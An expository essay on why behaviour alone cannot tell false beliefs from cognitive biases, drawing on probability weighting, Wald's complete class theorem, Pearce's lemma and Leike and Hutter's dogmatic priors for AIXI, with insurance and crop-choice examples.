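# False beliefs or cognitive biases: why choices alone do not tell them apart

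## One choice, two explanations

An observer can explain a person's poor choice in at least two ways. The person may have acted sensibly on a *false belief*, a probability that differs from the true or well-supported one. Or the person may have a *cognitive bias*, a systematic departure from correct updating on evidence, or from choosing what is best given one's beliefs and aims. Economists face this question when they estimate attitudes to risk from the insurance people buy, and computer scientists face it when they write programs that infer what people want from their behaviour. Both groups can often observe only behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits both explanations.

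Suppose someone has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 over the coming year, perhaps through the theft of a bicycle, and pays $130 for full cover. The average loss is only $100 (0.10 × $1,000), so the buyer pays $30 more than that. We can't tell why from the purchase alone.

On reading A, the buyer is wrong about the chance of theft. Suppose reward is linear in money, so that losing $1,000 is exactly ten times as bad as losing $100. Paying $130 for cover then makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of theft at 13% or more, because 0.13 × $1,000 = $130. The buyer believes the chance is roughly that high, and the purchase is reasonable given that belief.

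On reading B, the buyer knows perfectly well that the chance is 10% but gives it more weight than that when deciding. Psychologists call this probability weighting, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on it. They showed 25 graduate students gambles with stated odds and had them choose between each gamble and a series of sure amounts. The median student treated a 10% chance of losing $50 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, when the average loss is $5. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the choices with this function:

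w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision, and δ is a number that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for each student, with a median of 0.69. At p = 0.10 the numerator is 0.204 and the denominator is 1.200, which gives a weight of 0.17. With linear reward, a buyer like the median student would pay up to $170. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the pain of a loss grows a little more slowly than its size (as the size raised to the power 0.88). This lowers the maximum to just under $134, so the buyer still pays the $130.

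On reading C, the buyer has the right odds, gives them the right weight, and dislikes risk. For example, the buyer might own $2,000 in all and have logarithmic utility, meaning that every halving of wealth hurts equally. Losing $1,000 would then hurt 10.3 times as much as losing $130, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 would be slightly worse than a certain loss of $130.

Readings A and C are the older pair. Economists mostly model risk with expected utility theory, in which a person averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues note in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that, under this theory, people's attitudes to risk can differ only because extra wealth loses its value to them at different rates or because they hold different beliefs.

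### Why the purchase cannot decide

Write L(x) for how much a loss of x dollars hurts, and ω for the weight that the theft gets in the decision. On all three readings the buyer takes the cover whenever

ω × L(1,000) ≥ L(130).

Holding a false belief or overweighting a true one makes ω larger. A dislike of risk leaves ω at 0.10 and makes L(1,000) larger relative to L(130). We can infer from the purchase that the product on the left is large enough, but not which factor made it large.

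Changing the premium does not help tell the explanations apart. Suppose buyer A believes that the chance of theft is 13.3%, buyer B weights and values losses like the median student, and buyer C is the person with $2,000. All three buy at $133 and refuse at $134. Insuring a smaller item would distinguish this particular buyer C, who would pay only about $10.20 to cover a $100 loss at the same odds. A and B would each pay a little over $13.30, and their amounts would still match almost to the cent.

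Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, give a short proof that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Take any risk with a single loss that either happens or does not. Whether people misperceive the risk or overweight it, ω is some function of the true probability. The misperception account can therefore use the same function as the weighting account, and the two then predict the same choice at every premium, deductible and level of risk. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data of a given kind are *non-identifiable* from that kind of data, and collecting more of it will not tell them apart. Barberis (2013), in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, credits probability weighting with explaining low insurance deductibles, overpriced stock-market flotations and several other puzzles, but acknowledges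 that each could instead be explained by people overestimating rare events.

A person's *policy* is the complete rule for what they do in every situation, and it is all that an observer with unlimited behavioural data would know. The purchase at $130 is one small part of it. The *reward function* describes numerically what the person wants; economists and philosophers call it utility. Beliefs and a *decision rule* connect the reward function to the policy. The decision rule selects an action given the person's beliefs and reward function, for example the action that maximises expected reward. Beliefs and decision rule together make up the *planner*, a term that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. On reading A, the fault is in the beliefs, and on reading B, it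 is in the decision rule. On reading C, the planner has no fault and the reward function explains the purchase.

To *rationalise* behaviour is to find beliefs, or beliefs and a reward function, that would make it optimal. The purchase is rationalised by a belief in reading A and by a reward function in reading C. In reading B it remains a mistake, at least if overweighting counts as one.

The word "prior" also needs care, because the buyer and the observer each have one. The *person's prior* is what the buyer believed to begin with. Buyer A may have started out as though they had already seen four thefts in twenty years, a rate of 20%. Ten years without a theft lower this to four in thirty, the 13.3% above. A's belief is still false, even though A updated it correctly. The *observer's prior* is how probable the observer thought each reading was before seeing the purchase. An observer who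 gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has the same probabilities afterwards, since all three readings predicted the purchase with certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until someone specifies how probable the various planners are.

The observer's prior can strongly influence which explanation they accept without anybody noticing. Suppose the buyer makes the same purchase but has $33,000 instead of $2,000. To pay $130 on reading C, the buyer now needs a coefficient of relative risk aversion (the usual measure of how sharply utility curves) of about 19, where logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1. Many observers would find that implausible and drop reading C. They may well be right, but their reason comes from what they think people are generally like, not from the purchase.

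### What would split a false belief from a bias

To tell Buyer A from Buyer B, the observer needs a risk whose probability the buyer knows. The observer can put 100 balls in an urn, let the buyer count the red ones, and ask whether the buyer would rather lose $1,000 if the bicycle is stolen or if a red ball is drawn. The observer then changes the number of red balls until the buyer has no preference. Buyer A, who thinks the chance of theft is 13.3%, reaches that point at about 13 red balls. Buyer B reaches it at 10, because B inflates a 10% chance by the same amount for the bicycle and the urn. Buyer C also reaches it at 10, because the two losses are the same size and hurt equally.

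The next step is to sell all three of them insurance against the urn.

| | Red balls that match the theft risk | Highest whole-dollar premium, 10 red balls | Highest whole-dollar premium, 50 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A (false belief) | 13 | $100 | $500 |
| Buyer B (overweighting) | 10 | $133 | $407 |
| Buyer C (dislike of risk) | 10 | $133 | $585 |

With 10 red balls, buyer A pays only the fair price, because A's false belief was about bicycles and doesn't affect how A judges the urn. With 50 red balls, buyers B and C also differ from each other. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights middling ones (w(0.50) is about 0.45), so buyer B now pays less than the average loss, while buyer C still pays more. Tversky and Kahneman's students behaved like buyer B. The median student valued a 10% chance of losing $200 at $23, above the average loss of $20,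 and a 50% chance of losing $200 at $89, below the average loss of $100. The students were shown the odds, so a mistaken belief about the odds is a poor explanation.

Wakker (2004) formalized the matching step as a theorem in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*. He writes the weight of an uncertain event E as W(E) = w(F(E)), where w is the person's weighting function for stated odds and F(E) is the stated probability that the person finds exactly as good to bet on as E. The matching probability gives F directly, whatever the shape of w, and in most experiments F behaves as a measure of belief should. Wakker states the result for gains and adds that similar results hold for losses.

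Matching can mislead, as Wakker himself discusses, because many people dislike unknown odds as such. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Matching then gives each colour in the unknown urn a "belief" below one half, so the two add up to less than one. A buyer with that dislike might accept 13 red balls to avoid the vaguer risk of theft, and be mistaken for buyer A. It is sensible to run the match twice, for "theft" and for "no theft", and to distrust the answer if the two numbers do not add up to 100.

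Some situations outside the laboratory can also help distinguish false beliefs from probability weighting. Barseghyan and colleagues' 2013 paper gives the example of people who insure against two different losses at once. In the modern version of probability weighting, the weight on a loss depends on whether it is the worst possible outcome, and a person can change which loss is worst by choosing different deductibles. A mistaken belief about the chance of theft does not depend on what other losses are possible. The two accounts can therefore predict different pairs of deductibles.

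Researchers can also ask people what they think the odds are. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends this to economists because observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming particular expectations.

### Two places where a bias can act

The buyers so far have had either a false belief or a bias, but real people can easily have both. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, predict decisions in two stages. People first judge how probable an event is, then treat that judgement much as they would treat stated odds. Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, use the same two stages and allow for a distortion in each. In the first, judged probabilities tend to be subadditive, which means that people give an event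 a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. In the second, the weighting function distorts the judged probability again.

Barberis describes how a person can overestimate a probability and then overweight that estimate. For example, a person may judge an event with a true probability of 0.001 to have a probability of 0.002, and then give it a weight above 0.002. In the bicycle case, somebody who misjudges the risk as 12% and then weights it like the median student acts on a weight of about 0.19. An observer who attributes the choice to only one cause will infer either a belief of 19%, which the person does not hold, or a stronger weighting function than the person has.

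The two labels can also overlap at the first stage, because a cognitive bias can produce a false belief. People often judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and Barberis suggests this as a reason why they overestimate risks that get heavy news coverage. Suppose that a buyer's neighbour lost a bicycle last month, and that the buyer gives this one vivid case far too much weight and arrives at 13.3%. The buyer's belief is false because of a cognitive bias, but the choice that follows is correct given that belief. Another buyer who updated correctly from an unlucky prior would also stop at 13 red balls, so an observer could not use the urn to tell the two apart without knowing what evidence each had seen and what each had believed before.

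A weighting function measured with stated odds also may not apply to risks people have learned about from experience. Barberis recounts experiments in which people drew samples from a gamble instead of reading a description of it, and then chose as if they gave rare events too *little* weight. This was partly because some participants drew small samples in which the rare event never came up. That part of the effect seems to reflect a lack of evidence more than a bias in how people chose.

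### Why the difference matters

Buyer A has the odds wrong and needs information. If A hears that the risk is 10% and believes it, they will stop paying $130 for insurance that is worth $100 to them. The same information won't help buyer B, who already knows the risk. B needs help with the decision, perhaps a reminder that ten years of cover costs $1,300 and ten years of theft costs $1,000 on average. Buyer C is best left alone, because talking them out of the insurance would save them $30 a year on average but make them worse off by their own standards.

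Reading B is the hardest to judge, because people disagree about whether overweighting is an error. Barberis calls overestimating a probability a mistake but says it is less clear that overweighting is one. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019) measured weighting in a representative household survey, using lotteries with real payouts, and found that people on average overweight unlikely extreme outcomes. Those who did so more strongly also held less diversified portfolios, which significantly lowered their return for the risk they took. Dimmock and colleagues conclude that the choices reflect preferences, not a poor grasp of probability or finance. If so, buyer B, like buyer C, should be left alone. Wakker disagrees about part of the pattern. He suggests that people respond weakly to changes in the middle of the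 probability scale because of limits of perception and thought, which sounds much more like something a person would want help with. The urn can show that buyer B overweights a known 10%, but not whether B would want to stop.

Researchers often choose between the explanations without testing them. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, looked at work on why consumers lose money by ignoring available information. The cause might be a friction, such as the time and effort of searching, or what they call a mental gap, such as a wrong prior. Most of the highly cited papers assumed that only one mechanism was present.

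## Which single decisions a belief can make rational

Buyer A paid $130 for bicycle insurance, believing that the chance of theft was about 13%. If reward is linear in money, someone who believes the chance is 90% should be willing to pay up to $900 to cover the $1,000 loss. But no belief about theft can justify a premium of $1,050, because the buyer would be down $1,050 whether or not the bicycle was stolen, while going without insurance would cost $1,000 at worst.

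Buying at $1,050 is a *dominated option*, one that does worse than some other option, or mixture of options, in every state considered possible. Some employees choose dominated options when they pick health plans that cost them more than another available plan no matter what care they need. If the observer knows the rewards and can list the possible states, and that list is finite, then dominated options are the only ones that no belief can make rational.

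### Two risky crops and a safe one

A grower must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Crop A pays 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Crop B pays the reverse, and crop C pays 4 either way.

Let p be the probability the grower assigns to a wet year. The expected reward is 10p from A, 10(1 − p) from B and 4 from C. Either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so the better of A and B always has an expected reward of at least 5, and C is never the best choice.

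Neither A nor B alone beats C in both kinds of year, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an average reward of 5 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. This matters even if the grower never tosses a coin. If the coin toss has a higher expected reward than C under some belief, then A or B must too, because the average of two numbers can't be larger than both of them.

Now suppose the reward for C is 6. C does at least as well as A when 10p ≤ 6 and at least as well as B when 10(1 − p) ≤ 6, so C is a best choice for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. An observer who sees the grower plant C and assumes the grower maximises expected reward can infer that p is in that range.

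Game theorists know the general version of this as Pearce's lemma, from *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984). In a game, the unknown state is what the other players will do. With finitely many actions, an action is a best reply to some belief about the others' choices exactly when no mixture of actions strictly dominates it, meaning that no mixture does better than it whatever the others do. (With several opponents, the belief may have to treat their choices as correlated.) A later note, *Equivalence between best responses and undominated*, extends the result from finite to compact sets of strategies, such as all prices from $0 to $100.

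### Wald's complete class theorem

So far the grower has had no evidence. Suppose now that C still pays 6, but before planting the grower gets a free forecast that is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry years. The grower then needs a policy for what to plant after each forecast. There are nine policies. The table gives seven, and the other two are also dominated.

| Policy | Average reward, wet year | Average reward, dry year | Prior chance of a wet year that makes it best |
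|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 86% or more |
| A after "wet", C after "dry" | 9.2 | 4.8 | 73% to 86% |
| A after "wet", B after "dry" | 8 | 8 | 27% to 73% |
| C after "wet", B after "dry" | 4.8 | 9.2 | 14% to 27% |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 14% or less |
| Always C | 6 | 6 | none |
| B after "wet", A after "dry" | 2 | 2 | none |

A grower who plants A whatever the forecast might be ignoring evidence, or might have had a prior so strong that one forecast could not change the decision. No single prior rationalises planting C after both forecasts, but an observer who saw only one of those choices could find a prior that rationalises it. Planting C after a "wet" forecast makes sense for a grower whose prior was between 14% and 27%, and planting C after a "dry" forecast makes sense for one whose prior was between 73% and 86%.

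The statistician Abraham Wald proved the general theorem in the 1940s. Call a policy *admissible* if no other policy, including random mixtures, does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Call it *Bayes* for a prior if no policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. For finitely many states, Wald's complete class theorem is that every admissible policy is Bayes for some prior. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, give a proof that also covers many infinite sets of states. The finite case needs only the following steps:

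1. Plot each policy as a point, with one coordinate for its average reward in each state. The policies in the table become seven points on a sheet of paper.
2. Add the mixtures. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the set S of all achievable points is convex, which means that it has no dents or holes.
3. Take an admissible policy with the point r = (r₁, …, rₙ), and let Q be the set of all points that are better than r in every state. S and Q have no point in common, because a policy at such a point would dominate the one at r.
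4. Q is convex as well. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can divide two convex sets that have no point in common. So there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, for which w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ for every x in Q and every s in S.
5. None of the weights is negative. If w₁ were negative, we could choose an x in Q with an enormous first coordinate, and the left-hand side would fall below the right.
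6. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one and form a prior π. Q contains points as close to r as we like, so π₁r₁ + … + πₙrₙ is at least as large as the same sum for any achievable s. The policy at r therefore has the highest expected reward under π.

Step 3 uses only the fact that no policy beats r in *every* state, so the same steps prove the harder half of Pearce's lemma, with actions in place of policies. The easier half is the point about the coin. If a mixture does better than an action in every state, it has a higher expected reward than that action under any belief, and so does at least one action in the mixture. Geometrically, with no forecast, C lies below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) if its rewards are (4, 4) and above it if they are (6, 6).

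The converse of the theorem is false, because a decision can be Bayes for some prior and still be inadmissible. Suppose a crop D pays 10 in a wet year and loses 2 in a dry one. A does as well as D when it is wet and better when it is dry, so D is inadmissible. But a grower who is certain of a wet year expects 10 from both, and D is then Bayes for that grower's prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the extra condition. With finitely many states and finite losses, a Bayes policy is admissible if its prior has full support, meaning that every state gets positive probability. If the grower gives a dry year any chance, A's expected reward is higher than D's.

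With infinitely many states, an admissible policy need not be Bayes for any prior. Duanmu and Roy note that this can happen even when the unknown state is a point in ordinary finite-dimensional space. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's version requires a compact set of states, average losses that vary continuously with the state, and a set of achievable losses that includes its lower edge. When these conditions fail, admissible policies are often limits of Bayes policies, or are optimal only for an "improper prior", whose weights add to infinity.

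An observer also can't tell whether behaviour is admissible just from how sensible or silly it looks. Suppose someone measures three or more unrelated quantities once each, with equal random error, and reports each measurement as the estimate. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use this sensible-looking policy as an example of a dominated one. If the aim is to minimise total squared error, the James–Stein estimator does better on average, whatever the true values are. It multiplies all the measurements by a common factor that usually shrinks them towards zero. The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible.

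### What the observer has to know

These results depend on the observer knowing which states the person considers possible and how much reward each outcome brings. If the observer is unsure of either, many more choices can be explained as rational.

The earlier case of the grower with no forecast, where C pays 4, changes if we add a third state, a late frost that destroys A and B but leaves C unharmed. C then pays (4, 4, 4), while the coin toss between A and B pays (5, 5, 0) and no longer dominates it. C is now a best choice for any grower who gives wet and dry years at most a 40% chance each, which requires giving frost at least 20%. If C is so scarce after a frost that it pays 40, a 2.5% chance of frost is enough when the remaining probability is split evenly between wet and dry.

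An observer who had left frost off the list would have called this grower irrational. The observer would have been wrong about the grower's beliefs, and should try to find out whether growers in the area worry about frost. But an observer can also invent a state to justify any choice. In the extreme case, this gives a dogmatic prior, on which every alternative leads to disaster. Even the $1,050 premium makes sense for someone who thinks the insurer will also replace a $5,000 laptop. If we can add any state we like, we learn almost nothing about the person by finding a belief that fits the choice.

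The observer may also be unsure about the rewards. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, points out that Pearce assumed the observer knows the players' preferences over mixtures of actions, while later economists assumed less. Knowing preferences over mixtures means knowing how much better 10 is than 4. If the observer knows only that 10 is better than 4, the grower's reward might be the square root of the payment, so that 10 is worth 3.16 and 4 is worth 2. Without any frost, the C that pays 4 is then a best choice for any p between 0.37 and 0.63.

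Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, showed that an observer who can adjust rewards in this way can rule out very little. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player has a prior and some private information, and each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Ledyard found that almost any behaviour could be the Bayesian equilibrium of some game. If a game's priors are positive, the observer can turn any combination of undominated strategies into an equilibrium by stretching each player's utility function, without changing the order in which the player ranks outcomes.

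The priors stay fixed throughout. Suppose the grower gives a wet year a 90% chance, so the expected payment is 9 for crop A and 4 for crop C. If a payment of 4 is worth 95% as much to this grower as a payment of 10, perhaps because 4 is enough to live on, C is still the better choice. For any probability p of a wet year below 1, some reward function of this kind makes C better. This fails at p = 1, where the choice is between a sure 10 and a sure 4, which is why the priors have to be positive. So an observer who is convinced that the grower's belief is accurate can still explain C by changing the reward function.

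### Is any behaviour optimal under some prior?

Computational psychiatrists fit mathematical models of belief and choice to what people do in experiments. Some of them assume that a person chooses optimally given a prior and a loss function (a reward function with the sign reversed), and try to infer both from the choices. To justify this, they cite the complete class theorem, which says that any admissible policy is optimal for at least one pair of prior and loss function. A looser version of the claim omits the word "admissible", so that any behaviour at all is optimal under some prior. On this view, even addiction might be correct reasoning from unusual beliefs.

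The looser claim is false if "prior" means what it means in Wald's theorem. The grower who plants B after a "wet" forecast and A after a "dry" one averages 2 in either kind of year, while following the forecast averages 8. Following the forecast therefore has the higher expected payoff under every prior over wet and dry years.

To rationalise this grower's choices, we have to change something else. The grower may believe that the forecast is wrong 80% of the time, in which case planting against it is right. But that is a belief about how forecasts are related to the weather, and Wald's theorem takes that relation as given. We could include the forecast's reliability in the unknown state, which would make the policy admissible, but as in the frost example, we would be enlarging the list of states until the behaviour fits. We could also change the loss function, since the grower may enjoy proving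 forecasters wrong. But if any loss function is allowed, we can rationalise any behaviour, because no choice is wrong for a person who cares equally about all outcomes. We don't need a theorem to show this, and it doesn't help us find out what somebody believes.

In addiction, whether a belief can make a choice rational depends on what the person expects from it. Suppose someone who is trying to stop drinking has a drink, and thinks the best possible evening is one where they stop after one drink. Drinking is then not dominated, and a strong enough belief that they will stop makes it the best choice. Wald's theorem guarantees that such a belief exists mathematically, but gives no reason to think that the drinker holds it. Now suppose the drinker expects to be worse off for drinking however the evening goes, and drinks anyway. If that accurately describes the drinker's rewards, the choice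 is dominated and no prior over those evenings can rationalise it. A psychiatrist who wants to attribute the drinking to unusual beliefs therefore needs evidence of the beliefs themselves, not only a model in which they would explain it.

### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

A single choice also reveals very little about the decision rule. Zambrano cites a result by Lo (2000) that an observer who sees one choice from a finite set of options cannot distinguish expected utility maximisation from any other model with one modest property. The property is, roughly, that replacing one of an option's outcomes with a better one never makes the option worse.

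Even a complete set of preferences may not determine a person's degrees of belief. According to representation theorems, if a person's preferences over all the available options are coherent in certain ways, then exactly one probability function, together with some utility function, represents that person as maximising expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, objected that the probability function is unique only if we already assume the expected utility rule. With a different rule, the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

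Zynda replaces the person's probability function p with, for example, b = 9p + 1, so an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. This is not a probability function on any scale, because the numbers for "wet" and "dry" add up to 11 while the number for "wet or dry" is 10. He then changes the decision rule to match. The usual rule adds up p(E) × u(E) over the events E, where u(E) is the utility of the option's outcome if E happens. The new rule adds up b(E) × u(E) − u(E). Since b(E) − 1 = 9p(E), every option's total is nine times its expected utility, and the ranking of options is unchanged.

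If a grower thinks wet and dry weather are equally likely and C pays 6, the usual totals are 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. With b = 5.5 for each kind of weather, the new totals are 45, 45 and 54. No choice between crops could reveal which of the two calculations, if either, the grower is doing.

This is a problem for realists about belief, who hold that degrees of belief are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. Since p and b fit the same preferences, those preferences don't show which one describes the grower's mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft paper, replies that both do, because they express the same beliefs on different scales. It compares them to measures of length. Suppose we recorded each length as 10 to the power of its value in metres. To combine the lengths of two rods laid end to end, we would multiply the numbers instead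 of adding them. We would also have to rewrite some laws of physics, but the rods would not change. In the same way, Zynda's rule is the expected utility rule rewritten for a different scale of belief.

Zynda suggested a more cautious realism, in which only what all the rival belief functions share is real. He argued that they share only a person's ranking of events from less to more likely. The draft rejects this by returning to the example of length. Addition works on only one of the two scales for rods, but it is still a fact about the rods that their lengths in metres add up.

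I find no such easy reply for two other constructions in the draft, and its author does not claim one.

We can keep the utilities, distort the probabilities, and then add a weighting function that undoes the distortion. Buyers A and B of the bicycle insurance differed in much the same way. The draft usually treats these as different psychologies, because only one of the two people has that kind of attitude to risk.

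The other construction lets the value of an outcome depend on the state. Suppose the grower thinks a wet year 90% likely, but a harvest of any given size is worth nine times as much in a dry year, when food is scarce. We can represent this by multiplying the rewards by 5/9 in a wet year and by 5 in a dry one. A's expected reward is then 0.9 × 5.56 = 5, B's is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and C's is 0.9 × 3.33 + 0.1 × 30 = 6. These match the expected rewards for the grower who thinks wet and dry equally likely and values a harvest the same in any weather. The two growers would therefore make the same choice from any set of crops, despite their very different beliefs. The draft shows that this construction works for any probability function that gives some chance to every state the original one did. An observer can conclude that the grower's probability is 50% only by assuming that a harvest is worth the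 same in any weather.

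## Sequences of actions, and the danger of attributing arbitrary beliefs

The grower who plants against the forecast, and so averages 2 a year instead of 8, could be acting rationally in any single year if they believed the forecast was wrong 80% of the time. But if the forecast turns out right in 16 of twenty years, that record is about 17 million (4¹²) times as likely if the forecast is right 80% of the time as if it is wrong 80% of the time. A grower who updates correctly will have dropped the belief by then, unless they began almost certain of it.

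A false belief can still explain everything the grower does, even though watching a whole sequence of actions seems to let an observer rule out more beliefs. Suppose the grower believes that following the forecast even once would ruin the soil for ever. Twenty poor harvests are no evidence against that, because the grower has never followed the forecast and so has not seen what would happen. For someone who believes it, planting against the forecast is the right thing to do.

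### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a general recipe for beliefs like this one. The paper is about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI starts with a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable environment. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of the future rewards the agent expects from it.

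The recipe works for any policy π that a computer could carry out, however foolish:

1. For each possible environment, build a copy. As long as the agent does what π prescribes, the copy produces the same observations and rewards as the original, with the same probabilities.
2. From the first action that π would not have taken, the copy pays nothing for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Give the copies most of the weight, in the same proportions as the originals, and leave the rest of the weight with the originals.

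Leike and Hutter make a single copy of the weighted average of all the environments, which has the same effect. They call the result the *dogmatic prior*.

Suppose the copies get a weight of 0.99. If the agent follows π, the copies give the same reward as the originals, so π is worth as much as it was before we added them. If the agent deviates, the copies give a reward of 0 and the originals give at most 1, so deviating is worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. So the agent will follow any π worth more than 0.01. If we count a harvest of 10 as a reward of 1, the grower's odd routine is worth 0.2. Switching to the forecast would be worth 0.8 if the soil survived, but the grower gives that only a 1% chance, so switching is worth 0.008.

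Theorem 7 in the paper is the general statement. For any computable policy π, any universal prior and any threshold ε above zero, there is a second universal prior under which π's next action is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's expected value under the first prior is still above ε. The proof gives the copies a weight of 1/(1 + ε), so a weight of 0.99 corresponds to a threshold just over 0.01.

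The condition about expected value matters because an agent that expects to earn nothing has no reason to avoid risking hell. If the forecast became perfect, planting against it would earn nothing. Once the grower had learned this, even a 1% chance that the soil would survive would be worth taking.

For finite lifetimes, Corollary 9 removes this condition, and π no longer has to be computable. An agent with finitely many possible actions and observations has only finitely many possible histories before it stops caring about rewards. The expected value of π is above zero after each of them, so we can set the threshold below the smallest of these values. So for any policy, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one at every step, provided the agent has followed it up to that point. This version applies to people, since their lives are finite.

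The grower's routine was dominated when the list of states contained only wet and dry years. Leike and Hutter show that no policy is dominated when the list contains every computable environment.

An observer can explain many policies by attributing a much weaker belief than 0.99. If π is worth V and the best alternative would be worth V* without the punishment, the agent keeps to π whenever it believes the probability of punishment is above 1 − V/V*. This threshold is lower when the shortfall is a smaller fraction of V*. It is 75% for the grower, but only 12.5% for someone who earned 7 when 8 was available.

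Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime. With two possible actions, it is as though a hidden coin toss decided each time whether to swap the agent's chosen action for the other one, so every choice has the same expected result. Similarly, if a grower believes that nothing they do makes any difference, none of their choices is a mistake given that belief.

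### Why experience never refutes it

Each year the grower plants against the forecast, sees the weather and brings in a harvest. The copies and the originals assign the same probability to what the grower sees, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1.

Telling the grower the truth would not help either. In Leike and Hutter's set-up, everything the agent perceives counts as an observation, including what other people say. A soil scientist's report that the field is safe is as likely in the copies as in the originals, so the grower's belief stays at 0.99. Buyer A, by contrast, would have stopped overpaying on hearing the true odds of theft.

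A good harvest in a year when the grower deviates from the policy would refute the belief. Suppose that after a "wet" forecast the seed merchant has only A left, so the grower has to plant it. Under every copy, a good harvest after any deviation has probability zero, so one good harvest that year would eliminate them all.

The belief also lasts only if the grower never experiments. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent using a different decision rule, Thompson sampling, eventually does as well as the best policy in the environments he considers. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. With a weight of 0.01 on the originals, the grower would follow the forecast on about one draw in a hundred. Whether a prior keeps someone in a bad routine for life or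 only for a time can therefore depend on their decision rule.

Many untested beliefs of this kind are sensible. Most people have never touched a live wire, but they have other evidence of the danger, such as warnings and accidents, which would have been less likely if live wires were harmless. The copies in the dogmatic prior are built so that no such evidence can exist. A real grower would also have neighbours who follow the forecast and whose soil is fine. To keep attributing the belief to the grower, the observer would have to add that the grower thinks their own field is different.

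### What goes wrong when any belief will do

An observer who may attribute any belief can explain everything the grower has done, but can't use the explanation to predict anything new. To construct the copies, the observer must already know the grower's complete policy. Suppose the forecasting service closes. The record of the last twenty years is compatible both with a policy of planting C when there is no forecast and with a policy of planting A. Each policy has its own dogmatic prior, with its own list of forbidden actions. If the observer predicts C, the prediction comes from a guess about the policy, not from the attributed belief.

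Attributing an arbitrary belief to someone is more harmful when somebody acts on that explanation. For example, a woman keeps $20,000 in an account that pays no interest. Her adviser assumes that she wants the highest safe return, infers that she thinks savings accounts are unsafe, and moves the money into one for her own good. But she may want the cash within reach because her brother often needs help at short notice. If so, the adviser has acted against her wishes because of a belief she never had. If she moves the money back, the adviser can treat this as further evidence of the same false belief.

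The opposite mistake is possible too, since she may have the wrong idea about savings accounts and miss out on interest every year because of it. The adviser could tell her that the deposits are insured. If she accepts this and still leaves the money where it is, fear of losing it probably wasn't the reason. If the adviser then decides that she must be dogmatic about savings accounts, the adviser is attributing to her a belief that no information could change, and none of her choices could show that she doesn't hold it. I think that is a good reason not to act on the attribution.

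### The dispute over just-so stories

Psychologists have had much the same argument about Bayesian models of the mind. In these models, a person combines a prior with evidence by Bayes' rule, and in many of them the person then makes the best decision for some utility function. Bowers and Davis (2012) object in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by altering the prior, the utility function or the assumed link between hypotheses and evidence after seeing the data.

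One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it in 2002 with a prior that most things move slowly. When contrast is low, the evidence is weaker, so the prior counts for more. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that at higher speeds, low contrast often makes objects seem to move *faster*. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that a Bayesian model could also fit this finding, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

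Bowers and Davis describe a similar move with utility functions. Goalkeepers facing a penalty save the most shots when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) suggested that jumping early is optimal for a goalkeeper who feels worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after jumping. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, using a utility function that counted only goals.

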